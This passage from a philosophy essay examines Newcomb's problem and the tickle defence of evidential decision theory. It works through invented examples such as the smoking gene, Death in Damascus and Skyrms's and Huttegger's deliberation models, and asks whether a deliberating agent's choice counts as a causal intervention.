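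Newcomb's problem has the same structure. If the choice is I and the set of boxes taken is A, M1 holds because the choice determines which boxes the agent takes. M3 fails because the agent's disposition influences both her choice and, through the prediction, the contents of the opaque box. If the choice is A instead, M1 also fails whenever the disposition produces the choice in the usual way. On Papineau's definition, the choice is not an intervention because it is correlated with whether the opaque box is full, which is another cause of the payoff.

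Predictability alone does not prevent a choice from being an intervention. If the predictor had locked her forecast in a drawer and tossed a coin to decide what to put in the opaque box, the choice could be an intervention with respect to the payoff, however accurate the forecast was. The choice is confounded only because she used her forecast to decide what to put in the box.

The earlier figures for a 99% accurate predictor can be split into a causal effect and confounding, as the exam results were. Two-boxers receive $979,000 less than one-boxers on average, although taking the second box adds $1,000. Confounding therefore accounts for $980,000 in favour of one-boxing. The raw correlation makes a $1,000 benefit look like a $979,000 loss, whereas at the school it made a real benefit look larger.

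### A parent who knows her own wealth

One might object that the school example concerns a population, while a decision belongs to a single agent. A parent knows whether she is wealthy, so she is not a random draw from the 1,000 households. If she is wealthy, the first row of the table gives her child a 90% chance of passing at one school and an 80% chance at the other. She learns nothing new about her wealth from her choice, so on this objection she can treat it as an intervention.

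The objection's figures are correct, and Papineau can accommodate the objection within his framework. He takes probabilities to hold within a "background field", a population in which certain quantities have fixed values. If the field contains only wealthy households, wealth does not vary and so cannot be correlated with the choice of school. If there are no other common causes, a choice that was confounded in the whole population is an intervention within this narrower one. Whether an act counts as an intervention therefore depends on the population as well as the outcome.

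However, this does not support the idea that deliberating turns a choice into an intervention, because the parent's wealth influences her decision as much as before. She avoids the error because she knows the common cause and can hold it fixed, as the adjustment formula does for each group in turn. If she didn't know whether she counted as wealthy, deliberating would not help her avoid the error in this way.

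Her knowledge also has to cover every common cause. Suppose that half the wealthy parents are especially ambitious for their children (the figures are again invented). Of the ambitious parents, 90% choose the expensive school, compared with 70% of the other wealthy parents. The children of ambitious parents pass 97% of the time at the expensive school and 92% at the ordinary one. For the other wealthy children, the rates are 81% and 76%. Combining the two groups gives the original first row: 80% of wealthy households choose the expensive school, and the pass rates are 90% and 80%. But the school's effect is only 5 points, so a parent who took account of her wealth but not her ambition would think the school twice as effective as it is.

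She may also know how ambitious she is, and if so she can correct for that too. But the objection works only if she can correct for every common cause, and some of the background factors Papineau has in mind are unknown. He assumes that rational agents typically lack full information about their situation, so they must rely on an average effect. In the simplest cases, this is the probability that the action will make the difference between getting the result and not getting it.

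Parents usually know roughly how much money they have, but the agent in Newcomb's problem may not know what the predictor noticed about her. Given the earlier figures for people's dispositions, an agent who knew she was disposed to take one box would assign a 99.5% probability to the opaque box being full, whichever choice she was considering. Her choice would give her no further evidence about the contents, just as the wealthy parent's choice gives the parent no further evidence about their wealth. To apply the objection to Newcomb's problem, we would have to show that an agent can learn this much about her disposition before she chooses.

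## The tickle defence

In the early 1980s the philosophers Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey defended evidential decision theory against critics who said that it goes wrong in Newcomb's problem. They argued that a reflective agent can learn enough about what is motivating her that her choice tells her nothing more about the prediction. Even an evidential decision theorist would then take both boxes.

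*Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) illustrates the idea with an agent who feels a tickle in her left little finger if and only if the predictor has filled the opaque box. Once she has noticed whether her finger tickles, her choice gives her no further evidence about the box, and the evidential score for taking both boxes is $1,000 higher than for taking only the opaque one. Predictors do not usually cause such sensations, so Eells appealed instead to the agent's own beliefs and desires, which every sophisticated agent has. A proposition that describes them is called a metatickle.

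### How Eells and Jeffrey argued

Eells supposes that a common cause lies behind the choice and the prediction. He assumes that it can lead a rational person to choose an option only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the option look best, and that the agent believes this about herself:

prediction ← common cause → beliefs and desires → choice

If she knows her beliefs and desires, the presence or absence of the common cause makes no further difference to how likely she is to choose either option. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the rest of the argument formally. Write T for the metatickle, C for the common cause, A for the act and S for the state of the world, such as a full box:

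- P(A | T, C) = P(A | T, not C)
- Independence is symmetrical, so P(C | T, A) = P(C | T, not A)
- Therefore P(S | T, A) = P(S | T)

The last line also requires that the act and the state be connected only through the common cause and the metatickle. Newcomb's problem meets this requirement if the common cause is the only link between the choice and the prediction, because the choice does not affect what is in the box.

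A common cause might instead affect how the agent decides, for example by making her follow evidential decision theory. According to Khan, Eells answers that the agent will think any such influence insignificant compared with her training, her genetic make-up and whatever else made her rational. This is plausible for a gene that makes people enjoy cigarettes, but less so for a predictor who studies how people reason about boxes. In Schwarz's example of the agent whose muscles sometimes twitch, the common cause is her tendency to follow one decision theory or the other.

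Jeffrey's version doesn't need a common cause. He observes that an agent acts on the beliefs and desires she has at the end of deliberation, when she has nearly settled what to do and has already taken account of what her choice indicates. He applies this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two prisoners who think alike must each decide whether to inform on the other. When a prisoner finishes deliberating, Jeffrey says, she knows nearly as much about the other's choice as she will after acting. Under his rule, ratificationism, she should choose the option that looks best by the estimates she expects to have once she has decided.

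### The smoking gene

The standard example for the defence comes from the statistician Ronald Fisher, who suggested that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. *Rational Decision Theory* (1983), a dissertation on the foundations of causal decision theory, lists it with Newcomb's problem among the well-known counterexamples to Jeffrey's theory. In reality smoking causes cancer. In the example it does not, and the gene produces the whole correlation:

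cancer ← gene → craving → smoking

Suppose that half the population has the gene. Of people with the gene, 90% crave cigarettes, compared with 10% of the others. Of people with the craving, 80% smoke, compared with 10% of those without it. Cancer affects 60% of people with the gene and 10% of people without it. In a population of 2,000, these invented rates give:

| | Smokers who get cancer | Non-smokers who get cancer |
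|---|---|---|
| People with the craving | 440 of 800 (55%) | 110 of 200 (55%) |
| People without the craving | 15 of 100 (15%) | 135 of 900 (15%) |
| Everyone | 455 of 900 (51%) | 245 of 1,100 (22%) |

Someone who looks only at the bottom row will see smoking as very bad news. If she values the pleasure of smoking at 1 unit and avoiding cancer at 100, her evidential score for smoking is about 27 units lower than for abstaining. But she can tell whether she craves a cigarette. If she does, her risk of cancer is 55% whether or not she smokes, and if she doesn't, it is 15% either way. Smoking then scores 1 unit higher in both cases, as it does for the causal theorist.

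Only 90% of people with her craving have the gene, so her estimate is 55% instead of the 60% she would reach after a genetic test. This difference doesn't affect her decision. Vassend (2022) points out in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* that the craving lies on the path from the gene to smoking, so holding it fixed removes the correlation just as holding the gene fixed would.

### Why the result matches an intervention

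The agreement between the two theories in this example follows from a general result. Let t be the state of the tickle, c the state of the common cause, a the act and y the outcome. Suppose that the common cause influences the act only through the tickle, that no other factor influences both the act and the outcome (except perhaps the tickle itself), and that neither the tickle nor the common cause is an effect of the act. Suppose also that every option has some probability for each combination of t and c that occurs. Then P(y | a, t) = P(y | do(a), t), and the proof has four steps:

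1. By the ordinary rule for averaging, P(y | do(a), t) = Σ P(y | do(a), t, c) P(c | do(a), t), where the sum runs over the values of c.
2. This equals Σ P(y | a, t, c) P(c | t). An intervention on the act does not change the tickle or the common cause, because they are not effects of the act. With both held fixed, no confounding remains, so observing the act and intervening to produce it give the same probability of y.
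3. This equals Σ P(y | a, t, c) P(c | a, t), because the tickle screens off the act from the common cause.
4. By the averaging rule again, this equals P(y | a, t).

In the smoking case, both sides equal 55% for people with the craving and 15% for people without it. Averaging these over the population gives 35% under both do(smoke) and do(abstain), so the adjustment formula also works with the tickle in place of the gene.

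An agent who knows her tickle can therefore evaluate her act as she would an intervention and still be an evidential decision theorist. Among people with the craving, smoking is unconfounded, so it counts as an intervention within that group on Papineau's definition. But the craving still makes people eight times as likely to smoke. If we treat smoking as the variable A, this violates Woodward's condition M1, which requires A's earlier causes to stop operating.

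Conditioning on the right variables also does not always reproduce causal reasoning. In Vassend's counterexample, someone with no technical skill owns a computer that works most of the time. She can tamper with it in one of two ways or leave it alone. Leaving it alone will not change how likely it is to work, and tampering in either way will make it less likely. An evidential decision theorist cannot accept both claims. If the owner gives each option some probability, her overall probability that the computer will work is a weighted average of its probabilities under the three options. If both ways of tampering put the probability below that average, leaving the computer alone must put it above, and so would count as evidence that the computer will work. Causal decision theory can accept both claims because its baseline is how the computer runs when nobody interferes.

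### Agents who misread their reasons

David Lewis replied to the defence in 1981, in a passage that Huttegger quotes. He accepted that it shows a fully rational agent cannot face a Newcomb problem, at least if rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought that decision theory should also advise partly rational agents. Such an agent may not know exactly how strong her beliefs and desires are before she acts, or something other than her beliefs and desires may influence her choice.

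In the smoking example, even a little ignorance of one's own cravings matters. Suppose that people judge correctly whether they have the craving 80% of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated to anything else. Among those who believe they have it, 54% of smokers and 34% of non-smokers get cancer, so introspection has reduced the gap from 28 points to 20. If their judgments were 99% accurate, the gap would still be 1.7 points, which is enough to make an evidential decision theorist abstain if they value the pleasure of smoking at 1 unit and avoiding cancer at 100.

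The prizes in Newcomb's problem allow even less correlation to remain. Evidential decision theory recommends taking both boxes only if the opaque box is less than 0.1 percentage points ($1,000 / $1,000,000) more likely to be full given one-boxing than given two-boxing. The agent must therefore know her reasons well enough to remove nearly all the correlation between her choice and the prediction.

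Huttegger answers that real people fall short of every normative theory. To follow causal decision theory, they must weigh all the relevant causal relationships, which may also be beyond them. He thinks we should compare the best versions of the two theories and treat separately the question of who can use them. He also borrows a point from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who finds it unclear how anyone could act on her beliefs without some access to them. This access may be unconscious, just as the beliefs may be.

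These replies are reasonable if the aim is to compare ideal agents, but they don't help the smoker who is unsure of her craving. A causal decision theorist can advise her without knowing anything about the craving. The smoker needs to know only that smoking does not affect her chance of cancer, because smoking is then better by 1 unit whatever that chance is.

José Luis Bermúdez uses self-knowledge to argue that realistic cases are not Newcomb problems. According to Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, Bermúdez holds that in realistic cases the agent can obtain all the readily available information about the prediction before she decides. Her act then gives her no new information, so evidential and causal decision theory agree. Bermúdez reserves the name "Newcomb problem" for cases in which the two theories disagree. Eells used a closely related argument to defend evidential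 decision theory.

In one of Gallow's examples, a voter finds herself going to the polls and takes this as evidence that others like her are going too. If she already knows how keen she is to vote, setting out may give her little further evidence about them. However, a small correlation between her choice and theirs might remain after she considers the evidence she can readily obtain, and the figures above show that a small correlation can be enough to change what evidential decision theory recommends.

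### Causes that bypass reasons

The defence also assumes that the common cause works only through the agent's reasons. Critics have questioned its assumptions from the beginning. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter published *Where the Tickle defence goes wrong* (1983) two years after Lewis's reply, and Huttegger lists Arif Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) among the later criticisms. Ahmed is sympathetic to evidential decision theory, and *Choice and Action*, a dissertation that defends Jeffrey's theory, also rejects the tickle defences. Rejecting the defence therefore need not lead to causal decision theory, because an evidential decision theorist can accept that the agent should take one box.

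Papineau gave a case in which part of the common cause's influence escapes the agent's notice. Arlo Costa, in a review of *The Roots of Reason*, the 2003 book in which it appears, quotes the details. A person is deciding whether to have a cigarette. She may have an addictive chemical in her blood that she cannot detect psychologically. The chemical causes cancer and also makes people smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. Whether she has it is independent of what she decides:

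decision → smoking ← chemical → cancer

The chances that she will smoke are:

| | With the chemical | Without the chemical |
|---|---|---|
| She decides to smoke | 99.9% | 95% |
| She decides not to smoke | 40% | 1% |

Suppose in addition that half of all people have the chemical, and that 60% of them get cancer, compared with 10% of the rest. Among people who decide to smoke, cancer affects 36% of those who go on to smoke and 11% of those who do not. Among people who decide against smoking, it affects 59% of those who smoke anyway and 29% of those who do not. Smoking and cancer therefore remain correlated even when agents know what they have decided. Papineau thinks the agent should smoke, and he sees no good way for evidential decision theorists to recommend smoking.

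The case is also a problem for Jeffrey's ratificationism. By her own estimates, someone who has decided to smoke would get better news if she ended up not smoking. Her decision therefore fails Jeffrey's test, although it does her no harm.

Arlo Costa replies that the evidential decision theorist can evaluate the decision instead of the act of smoking. The decision is independent of the chemical, so the chance of cancer is 35% whichever way she decides, and she may as well decide to smoke. This answer is attractive because she controls her decision but not the chemical's effect on her behaviour. But Arlo Costa concedes that the method seems to give incorrect results if smoking has even a slight effect on cancer. He suggests that one could then delete both arrows into smoking, as though a policy required or prohibited it. Deleting those arrows is Pearl's do(smoke) operation, so the evidential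 decision theorist would be using the causal theorist's calculation.

### Reasons that leave no alternative

The proof above also assumes that people with the same reasons sometimes choose differently. In the smoking example, 20% of people with the craving abstain, so we can compare them with those who smoke. If everyone with a given set of beliefs and desires smoked, the probability of cancer for an abstainer with those beliefs and desires would be undefined, so Jeffrey's formula could not score abstaining.

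We should expect two agents with the same beliefs, desires and decision rule to choose alike unless their options are tied. So the more completely a metatickle describes an agent's reasons, the better it screens off the common cause, but the less likely she is to choose anything other than what those reasons favour. This is awkward for the tickle defence because it is meant to apply to fully rational agents.

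A defender can answer that the probabilities describe the agent's own uncertainty. While she deliberates, she may know what she believes and wants without having worked out which option is best, so both options remain open as far as she knows. When an option's probability reaches zero, Huttegger fills in the missing conditional probability by continuity, using the value it approaches as the option's probability shrinks. No record of people with those reasons could confirm that value.

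Even if people with the same reasons do choose differently, the tickle defence works only if the source of the difference is unrelated to the common cause. Suppose the gene also makes the craving harder to resist, so that among people with the craving, 90% of those with the gene smoke and only 50% of those without it do. Then 57% of the smokers in this group get cancer, compared with 42% of the abstainers. The craving is as noticeable as before, but it no longer screens off smoking from cancer.

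### A predictor who knows more than the agent

The same difficulty arises in Newcomb's problem if the predictor can detect more than the agent's reasons. Suppose 1,000 people have the same beliefs and desires about the boxes, as far as any of them can tell. Half take one box and half take both, and the predictor correctly predicts the choices of 90% of each group.

| | Full box | Empty box |
|---|---|---|
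| 500 people take one box | 450 | 50 |
| 500 people take both boxes | 50 | 450 |

Everyone in the table has the same tickle, so holding it fixed changes neither calculation. The evidential expected value is $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing, the same as for someone who had never examined her reasons. The causal calculation still favours two-boxing by $1,000.

This predictor cannot be relying on reasons alone. If she knew only what the agents know about themselves, her predictions would be independent of their choices within the group, and she would be right half the time however she guessed. More generally, if a fraction r of the people with certain reasons take one box, a predictor who knows only those reasons can be right about them no more often than r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. Such a predictor can be right 99% of the time only if, on average, at least 99% of people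 with the same reasons make the same choice. The tickle defence therefore works best against an accurate predictor when reasons almost determine the choice, and in that case almost nobody with those reasons chooses the other option.

A defender might doubt that the 1,000 people have the same reasons. Perhaps the one-boxers want the million slightly more, or are slightly less impressed by the argument for taking both, and the predictor's brain scan detected this. That could well be true, but it helps an agent only if she can detect the difference too. If she can't, she is one of Lewis's partly rational agents, who cannot quite tell how strong their beliefs and desires are.

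Huttegger accepts that an agent may believe the predictor knows more than she does about how she makes decisions, and he sees nothing obviously irrational in this. But he thinks the belief puts her in a peculiar position. He says an agent acts with integrity if her choice depends purely on her beliefs, her desires and a decision rule she endorses. If her metatickle contains everything deliberation can reveal and still fails to screen off her choice from the prediction, she must think something else influences her. Huttegger limits his defence to agents who act with integrity, whom he considers the most natural subjects of decision theory. This excludes the people in the table, although they still have to choose.

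### Deliberation as the source of self-knowledge

Huttegger's main complaint about Eells and Jeffrey is that they hardly explain how an agent acquires the knowledge their argument requires. Brian Skyrms tried to model this process in the 1980s. In his model, the agent assigns each option a probability, which is her confidence that she will choose it. She becomes more confident of choosing whichever option currently has the higher expected value. As her confidence changes, she gains evidence about the prediction, and this evidence may change the expected values.

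If the probabilities of a full box given each choice stayed fixed, an evidential decision theorist in Newcomb's problem would almost always end up taking one box. To capture the tickle defence, Skyrms let the gap between the two probabilities shrink to zero as the agent became certain of either choice. He found that this was not enough to make her take both boxes.

Suppose the gap is 80 percentage points when she is undecided and shrinks in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is her probability of taking both boxes. She begins by leaning towards one box, so p falls, and the gap falls with it. When p reaches about 0.03%, the gap is a tenth of a percentage point and the two options have equal expected value. If p fell any further, taking both boxes would look better and p would rise again. She therefore remains almost sure that she will take one box but, as Skyrms puts it, "never free of those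 nagging Eellsian doubts". With these figures, she would become certain of taking both boxes only if she started out more than 99.97% confident that she would.

Eells responded in 1984 with a model in which the agent also feels some urgency to act, which discourages her from staying undecided. Huttegger objects that a tendency to hurry or procrastinate is not part of the agent's preferences about outcomes, so Eells has in effect proposed a new decision theory. He also doubts that urgency by itself would lead her to take two boxes instead of one.

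Huttegger changes a different part of the model. He sees no reason for the agent to stop deliberating when two options are tied, as long as her choice is still correlated with the prediction. In his version, the gap between the two conditional probabilities closes as she deliberates, because she is learning about her own inclinations, and it does not reopen. The gap does not depend on how confident she is about her choice.

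Suppose the gap starts at 80 points and halves with each round of deliberation. At first she leans towards taking one box. After ten rounds the gap is about 0.08 points, below the 0.1-point threshold, so taking both boxes has the higher expected value and she begins to lean towards both. If she continues, she becomes certain that she will take both. Huttegger shows that this happens wherever she starts and for a wide range of assumptions about the speed of each process. Her final belief about the opaque box depends on further assumptions. In one version she thinks it equally likely to be full or empty, and in another she becomes certain that it is empty.

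The result depends on the assumption that the gap closes. Huttegger defends this assumption by saying that deliberation generates information, but he also says that it does not always do so and that some evidence may remain out of reach. For the 1,000 people with the same reasons, the gap is 80 points because the predictor tracks something they cannot detect. If one of them lowered her estimate of the gap as she deliberated, the estimate would become less accurate. Huttegger's model shows how an agent could reach the conclusion Eells and Jeffrey wanted if her deliberation reveals nearly all the relevant evidence, but it gives no independent reason to think that it will.

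### Death in Damascus

Khan tests Huttegger's model on a problem in which causal decision theory has no dominant option to recommend. Tereza meets Death in Damascus, and he tells her that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death has already written down the city where he will look for her, and he is a reliable predictor of where she will be. Survival is worth 10 units to her, and fleeing costs 1:

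| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Tereza stays | 0 | 10 |
| Tereza flees | 9 | −1 |

An evidential decision theorist who has not reflected on her reasons will stay, because she expects to meet Death in either city and staying saves the cost of the journey. A causal decision theorist finds the choice unstable. As she becomes confident that she will stay, she has reason to think that Death will be in Damascus, so fleeing looks better, but as she becomes confident that she will flee, staying looks better. Some causal theorists, including James Joyce, let her deliberate until she reaches a probability of fleeing at which the two options are equally good. Khan gives this probability as 0.474, although with these payoffs and a Death who is right 99% of the time it is about 0.449. The exact figure does not affect Khan's argument.

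In Huttegger's model, an evidential decision theorist does not generally reach that point. Let x be the probability that Death goes to Aleppo if Tereza stays, and z the probability that he goes there if she flees. Staying scores 10x and fleeing scores 9 − 10z, so they are tied when x + z = 0.9. Khan supposes that deliberation brings x and z together at their average, because Tereza has no reason to trust one more than the other. Their sum doesn't change, so an option that looks better at the start looks better throughout. If Death is 99% reliable, x starts at 0.01 and z at 0.99. Their sum is 1, which is more than 0.9, so staying looks better and Tereza becomes certain that she will stay.

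In Newcomb's problem, the options are tied when the difference between the two conditional probabilities is a tenth of a percentage point. Deliberation shrinks that difference, so it eventually carries the agent past the tie, whatever the details of the process. The details do matter in Death in Damascus, where Khan finds that an evidential decision theorist would reach Joyce's answer only if her deliberation started at exactly the right place, or if it followed a different path and removed the correlation at exactly the right moment. Khan thinks a reconciliation on these terms is forced.

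The two theories differ here because the model removes a correlation that agents still use in causal deliberation. Once Tereza's choice gives her no evidence about where Death will be, growing confident that she will stay no longer makes Damascus seem more dangerous. Joyce's agent chooses by causal effects but still treats her changing inclinations as evidence about Death's location.

Eells used an example to argue that causal decision theory needs a metatickle defence too. When no option is dominant, the scores the theory gives to options depend on how likely the agent thinks each state is, and she may have to decide how much her own inclinations reveal about the state. The theory does not need the defence in Newcomb's problem, where, as Gallow points out, its advice is the same whether or not anyone can predict the choice. Huttegger adds that a causal decision theorist whose metatickle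 is incomplete is no better placed than an evidential one to say that her choice depends only on her reasons. He concludes that she may choose correctly, but for the wrong reasons.

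## The chooser's own point of view

Some philosophers hold that a person making a choice may treat her act as an intervention because, from her own standpoint, the act starts with her. On their view, she may do so even if an observer who knows what shaped her choice can see that it is confounded.

### Choices without a history

Menzies and Price built this standpoint into their account of causation. They defined an agent probability as the probability of a result given an act, supposing that the agent performs the act freely and that nothing earlier led to her choice. Roughly, A causes B if B has a higher agent probability given A than without it.

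Someone about to push the barometer's needle supposes that her choice has no earlier causes. The air pressure then doesn't affect what she does, so the agent probability of a storm is 45% for either setting. In Newcomb's problem, the same supposition means that the agent's disposition doesn't influence her choice. With the earlier figures, the opaque box then has a 50% chance of being full whichever option she considers. In both cases the agent probability equals the probability under do(a), because supposing that a choice has no earlier causes amounts to supposing an intervention. The real choice still has earlier causes, and the agent may know a good deal about them.

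Woodward objected that a free act can fail to be an intervention, and Price accepts this. Price compares the agent's standpoint to colour vision. People trust the colours they see until they learn that some conditions, such as unusual lighting, mislead them. Similarly, an agent can treat her own acts as a reliable guide to what causes what, and correct herself when she learns of a problem. The standpoint is therefore a sensible default, but learning that someone has predicted her choice seems to be the kind of information that should make her correct herself.

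Price also describes how someone who is deliberating divides matters into options and fixtures. Her options include what she controls directly and what she can bring about by controlling it. Everything else is a fixture, including whatever she knows, or could in principle find out, before she chooses. She can't treat the same fact as both already known and still to be decided. Where she draws the line depends on her situation. When a patient dies for lack of antibiotics, people rarely blame a stranger in a distant city who could have brought some, because they treat the stranger's behaviour as a fixture.

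The contents of the opaque box are harder to classify. A two-boxer will say that the agent could in principle look inside before choosing, so the contents are a fixture. A one-boxer may reply that the problem rules out looking, and that the agent can bring about the contents indirectly. Price's description of deliberation does not settle this disagreement.

### Can a deliberating agent predict her own choice?

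If an agent can't know while deciding what she will do, perhaps she can't assign probabilities to her options either. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn defended this thesis for all her present options, but allowed that she may have probabilities for choices she will face later. Levi summed it up by saying that deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes the thesis from the weaker claim that she can't be certain which option she will choose.

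Their main argument relies on the idea that bets measure probabilities. Suppose a bet pays $200 if it rains, and someone is equally willing to buy or sell it for $90. Her betting rate for rain is then 90/200, or 0.45, which is also her probability for rain.

Bets on her own acts are different because she can make sure of winning, so only a bet's net gain matters to her. Suppose that act A is worth $10 to her and act B is worth $15. If a bet on A costs $90 and pays $100, she should buy it and do A, which brings her $20 in total, compared with $15 for B. If the bet costs $1 and pays $4, she should refuse it and do B, because buying it and doing A would bring her only $13. She therefore accepts a bet on A at 90 cents per dollar of payout and refuses one at 25 cents. No probability for A can explain this, because anyone willing to pay 90 cents for a chance of a dollar should be glad to pay 25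 cents for it.

*Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) finds the same result in the work of Frank Ramsey. In 1926, Ramsey defined degrees of belief by the gambles a person would accept. A prize for accepting a gamble makes accepting it more attractive, but doesn't show how likely the person thought she was to accept.

Rabinowicz replies that this shows only a limit on what bets can measure. If offering a bet on an event changes how likely the event is, the bet no longer reveals the person's probability, but she may still have one. Similarly, a hot thermometer can warm a small sample of liquid and misreport its original temperature, but the sample still had one. He also points out an awkward consequence of the thesis. An agent may have good evidence on Monday that she will probably choose A on Tuesday. When she deliberates on Tuesday, she must give up that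 estimate, even though she remembers the evidence and nothing has undermined it. A defender could answer that the estimate is still available to her as a thinker, though not as a chooser.

In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi objects that Rabinowicz misdescribes the thesis. Levi says that he disallows assigning belief probabilities to options, but that neither he nor Spohn rules out betting rates for them.

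James Joyce also rejects the thesis. In *Levi on causal decision theory* he argues that an agent's beliefs about her own decisions are self-fulfilling, and that this explains why probabilities for one's own acts seem paradoxical. He adds that causal decision theory does not force agents to predict themselves. This is right for Newcomb's problem, where taking both boxes is dominant. But Joyce's treatment of Death in Damascus uses the agent's changing confidence that she will flee, and *Decision and foreknowledge* states causal decision theory for agents who have a credence for each of their acts.

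Liu and Price think much of this dispute is verbal, because Joyce counts some states as beliefs that Ramsey would have counted as intentions. They find agreement in what Joyce calls the Evidential Autonomy Thesis, the claim that a deliberating agent may "legitimately ignore any evidence she might possess about what she is likely to do".

### What the agent may still believe about the box

For Newcomb's problem, the more important question is how likely the box is to be full given each choice. An agent can judge this without predicting what she will choose, just as a doctor can know how likely a patient is to recover after surgery without having any idea whether the patient will agree to it.

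Rabinowicz uses this point to defend evidential decision theory against Levi and Spohn. Textbooks usually define P(y | a) as P(y and a) divided by P(a), which is undefined if the agent has no probability for the act. But an evidential theorist can let her have conditional probabilities without one, as long as they are consistent with each other. An agent with no opinion about whether she will take one box can still believe that 99% of one-boxers and 1% of two-boxers find a full box. The evidential scores are still $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. So even if Levi and Spohn's thesis is right, it does not make the choice independent of the prediction.

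Rabinowicz also observes that enough evidence about the correlation can bring back a probability for the act. Let a be the agent's probability that she will take one box, and f her probability that the opaque box is full. Her beliefs about one-boxers and two-boxers give

f = 0.99a + 0.01(1 − a).

Suppose she also believes that 99% of people with full boxes take one box, and that 1% of people with empty boxes do. Then

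a = 0.99f + 0.01(1 − f).

Both equations hold only if a and f are 0.5, so her beliefs commit her to a 50% probability of taking one box.

Jeffrey tried to deal with Newcomb problems through ratificationism, but later doubted that it worked. In his late work he argued that they are not decision problems, because the agent has so much evidence connecting her choice with the prediction that she can't regard her choice as a cause of the outcome, and so can't see herself as choosing freely. The equations above illustrate how evidence might leave no room for a decision. If she holds all four conditional probabilities fixed, her probability of taking one box must stay at 50% however long she deliberates.

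Joyce answered Jeffrey in 2007, arguing that an agent's beliefs about what she is about to do are closely tied to the immediate causes of her doing it. When she decides to take both boxes, she creates new evidence that she will, and this evidence can outweigh whatever she believed beforehand. She can therefore reject the 50% estimate and still see herself as deciding.

This is a good answer to the worry about freedom, but it does not make her choice independent of the prediction. Once she is sure that she will take both boxes, she should be 99% sure, given the predictor's record, that the opaque box is empty. Joyce concludes that Newcomb problems are real counterexamples to evidential decision theory. They can be counterexamples only if the choice gives the agent evidence about the box, because otherwise evidential and causal decision theory would agree.

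### Acting on something other than one's evidence

Stern asks more of the deliberating agent. His correction requires the homeowner with the crystal ball to treat the fallen door as though a separate intervention had produced it. This needs defending, because Bayesians normally update on exactly what they have learned. The homeowner has learned that her door will be down, but not that it will be down for reasons unrelated to her choice and the burglar's.

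Stern defends the correction with a view of choice that he traces to Ramsey. On this view, a genuine choice must be both causally and evidentially autonomous. Evidential autonomy means that the choice is independent of everything the agent already has evidence about. In ordinary cases, an agent who thinks of herself as intervening secures both kinds of autonomy, because an intervention is uncorrelated with anything it does not influence. Someone who has seen the future has evidence about an effect of her choice, so she must secure evidential autonomy separately. Ramsey wrote in 1929 that "to us now what we do affects only the probability of the future", although the same act may later be a sign of the past.

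Under Stern's rule, the homeowner should put the chance of a burglary at 1 in 1,000 whether or not she kicks down the door, so she has no reason to hurt her foot. But suppose she leaves the door alone and an insurer then offers her burglary insurance. Buying it does not affect the door, so Stern's rule does not apply to this second choice. If only a burglar is now likely to break the door, she should think a burglary almost certain and be willing to pay a high premium. Her only new evidence about the burglar is that she did not kick down the door herself, and she could have taken that into account from the start.

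Stern accepts that the probabilities an agent uses in choosing can differ from what she ought to believe. He says that while the homeowner deliberates, she need only consider the possibility that the door will fall for unrelated reasons, but he does not say that she should be certain of it. He also acknowledges that someone could use this departure from Bayesian updating to argue against causal decision theory.

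In Newcomb's problem, evidential autonomy does not help the causal theorist. The agent has no direct evidence about what is in the opaque box, so her choice can be independent of everything she has evidence about and still be correlated with what the box contains. Stern makes the same point about the smoking gene. The causal theorist's result comes from causal autonomy, which requires the agent to represent herself as intervening even if she is not.

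### An agent who has seen the predictor's record

Suppose the agent has the results for 1,000 earlier players. Of the 500 who took one box, 495 found the million, compared with 5 of the 500 who took both. All the players deliberated, so the results already reflect whatever difference deliberating makes, as with the parents choosing a school.

The new agent would be ignoring evidence if she set the record aside and supposed that the opaque box has a 50% chance of being full whichever option she takes. Suppose she decides to take both boxes and, before she opens them, a bookmaker offers her an even bet of $100 that the opaque box is full. If she still relied on the 50% estimate, she would think the bet fair. But according to the record, people in her position lose it 99 times in 100, for an average loss of $98, so she should refuse. She had the same evidence before she decided and could have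 worked this out then.

The chooser might doubt that anyone could predict a free agent so well. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) proves that no prediction can be accurate if the agent learns it and always does the opposite, even if the predictor has full information about the agent and her circumstances. But in Newcomb's problem the predictor keeps the prediction secret, so the agent can't defy it in this way.

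Alternatively, a causal decision theorist can accept that her choice is evidence about the prediction. *Regret and instability in causal decision theory* (Joyce, 2012) argues that rationality requires an agent to maximise causal expected utility in light of all the available evidence about what her acts are likely to cause. The record shows that choices and predictions are correlated, but not that choices cause predictions. She can therefore still take both boxes while expecting the opaque one to be empty. She ignores no evidence, but she no longer claims that her choice is an intervention from her own point of view.

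### Price and Liu's dilemma

Joyce's position requires the agent to know what her act causes before she works out what is rational. Price and Liu (2018), in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, argue that this is a problem when the causal facts are in dispute. In their example, taken from the philosopher Michael Dummett, a man finds that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it does not contain a bill. He keeps this up for months and can find no ordinary explanation. Price and Liu add a charge of tuppence for saying the word. The envelope already contains a bill or it doesn't, so saying nothing is the dominant option, but Dummett thought it would be rational to say "Click!".

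In 1954 Dummett called the connection between saying "Click!" and the earlier absence of a bill quasi-causal, but ten years later he was willing to describe such cases as backward causation. If saying "Click!" does cause the absence, causal decision theory itself recommends paying the tuppence. Similarly, a one-boxer can claim that declining the $1,000 causes the predictor to have filled the opaque box.

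A causal theorist who rejects this claim can use a criterion for causation that does not mention rational action, such as the rule that causes never come after their effects. Price and Liu ask why a rational agent should respect that criterion when people who ignore it end up richer. She can instead define a cause as whatever it is rational to use as a means. But then she must know whether one-boxing is rational before she can say what it causes, so she can't use causal decision theory to decide what to do.

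The chooser might appeal instead to what would have happened otherwise. A two-boxer says that if she had taken one box, she would have been $1,000 poorer. The one-boxer replies that the predictor would then have filled the box. Stipulating that causation works in the ordinary way doesn't help either. In Price and Liu's view, this only brings back the question of why ordinary causation should guide action in such an unusual case.

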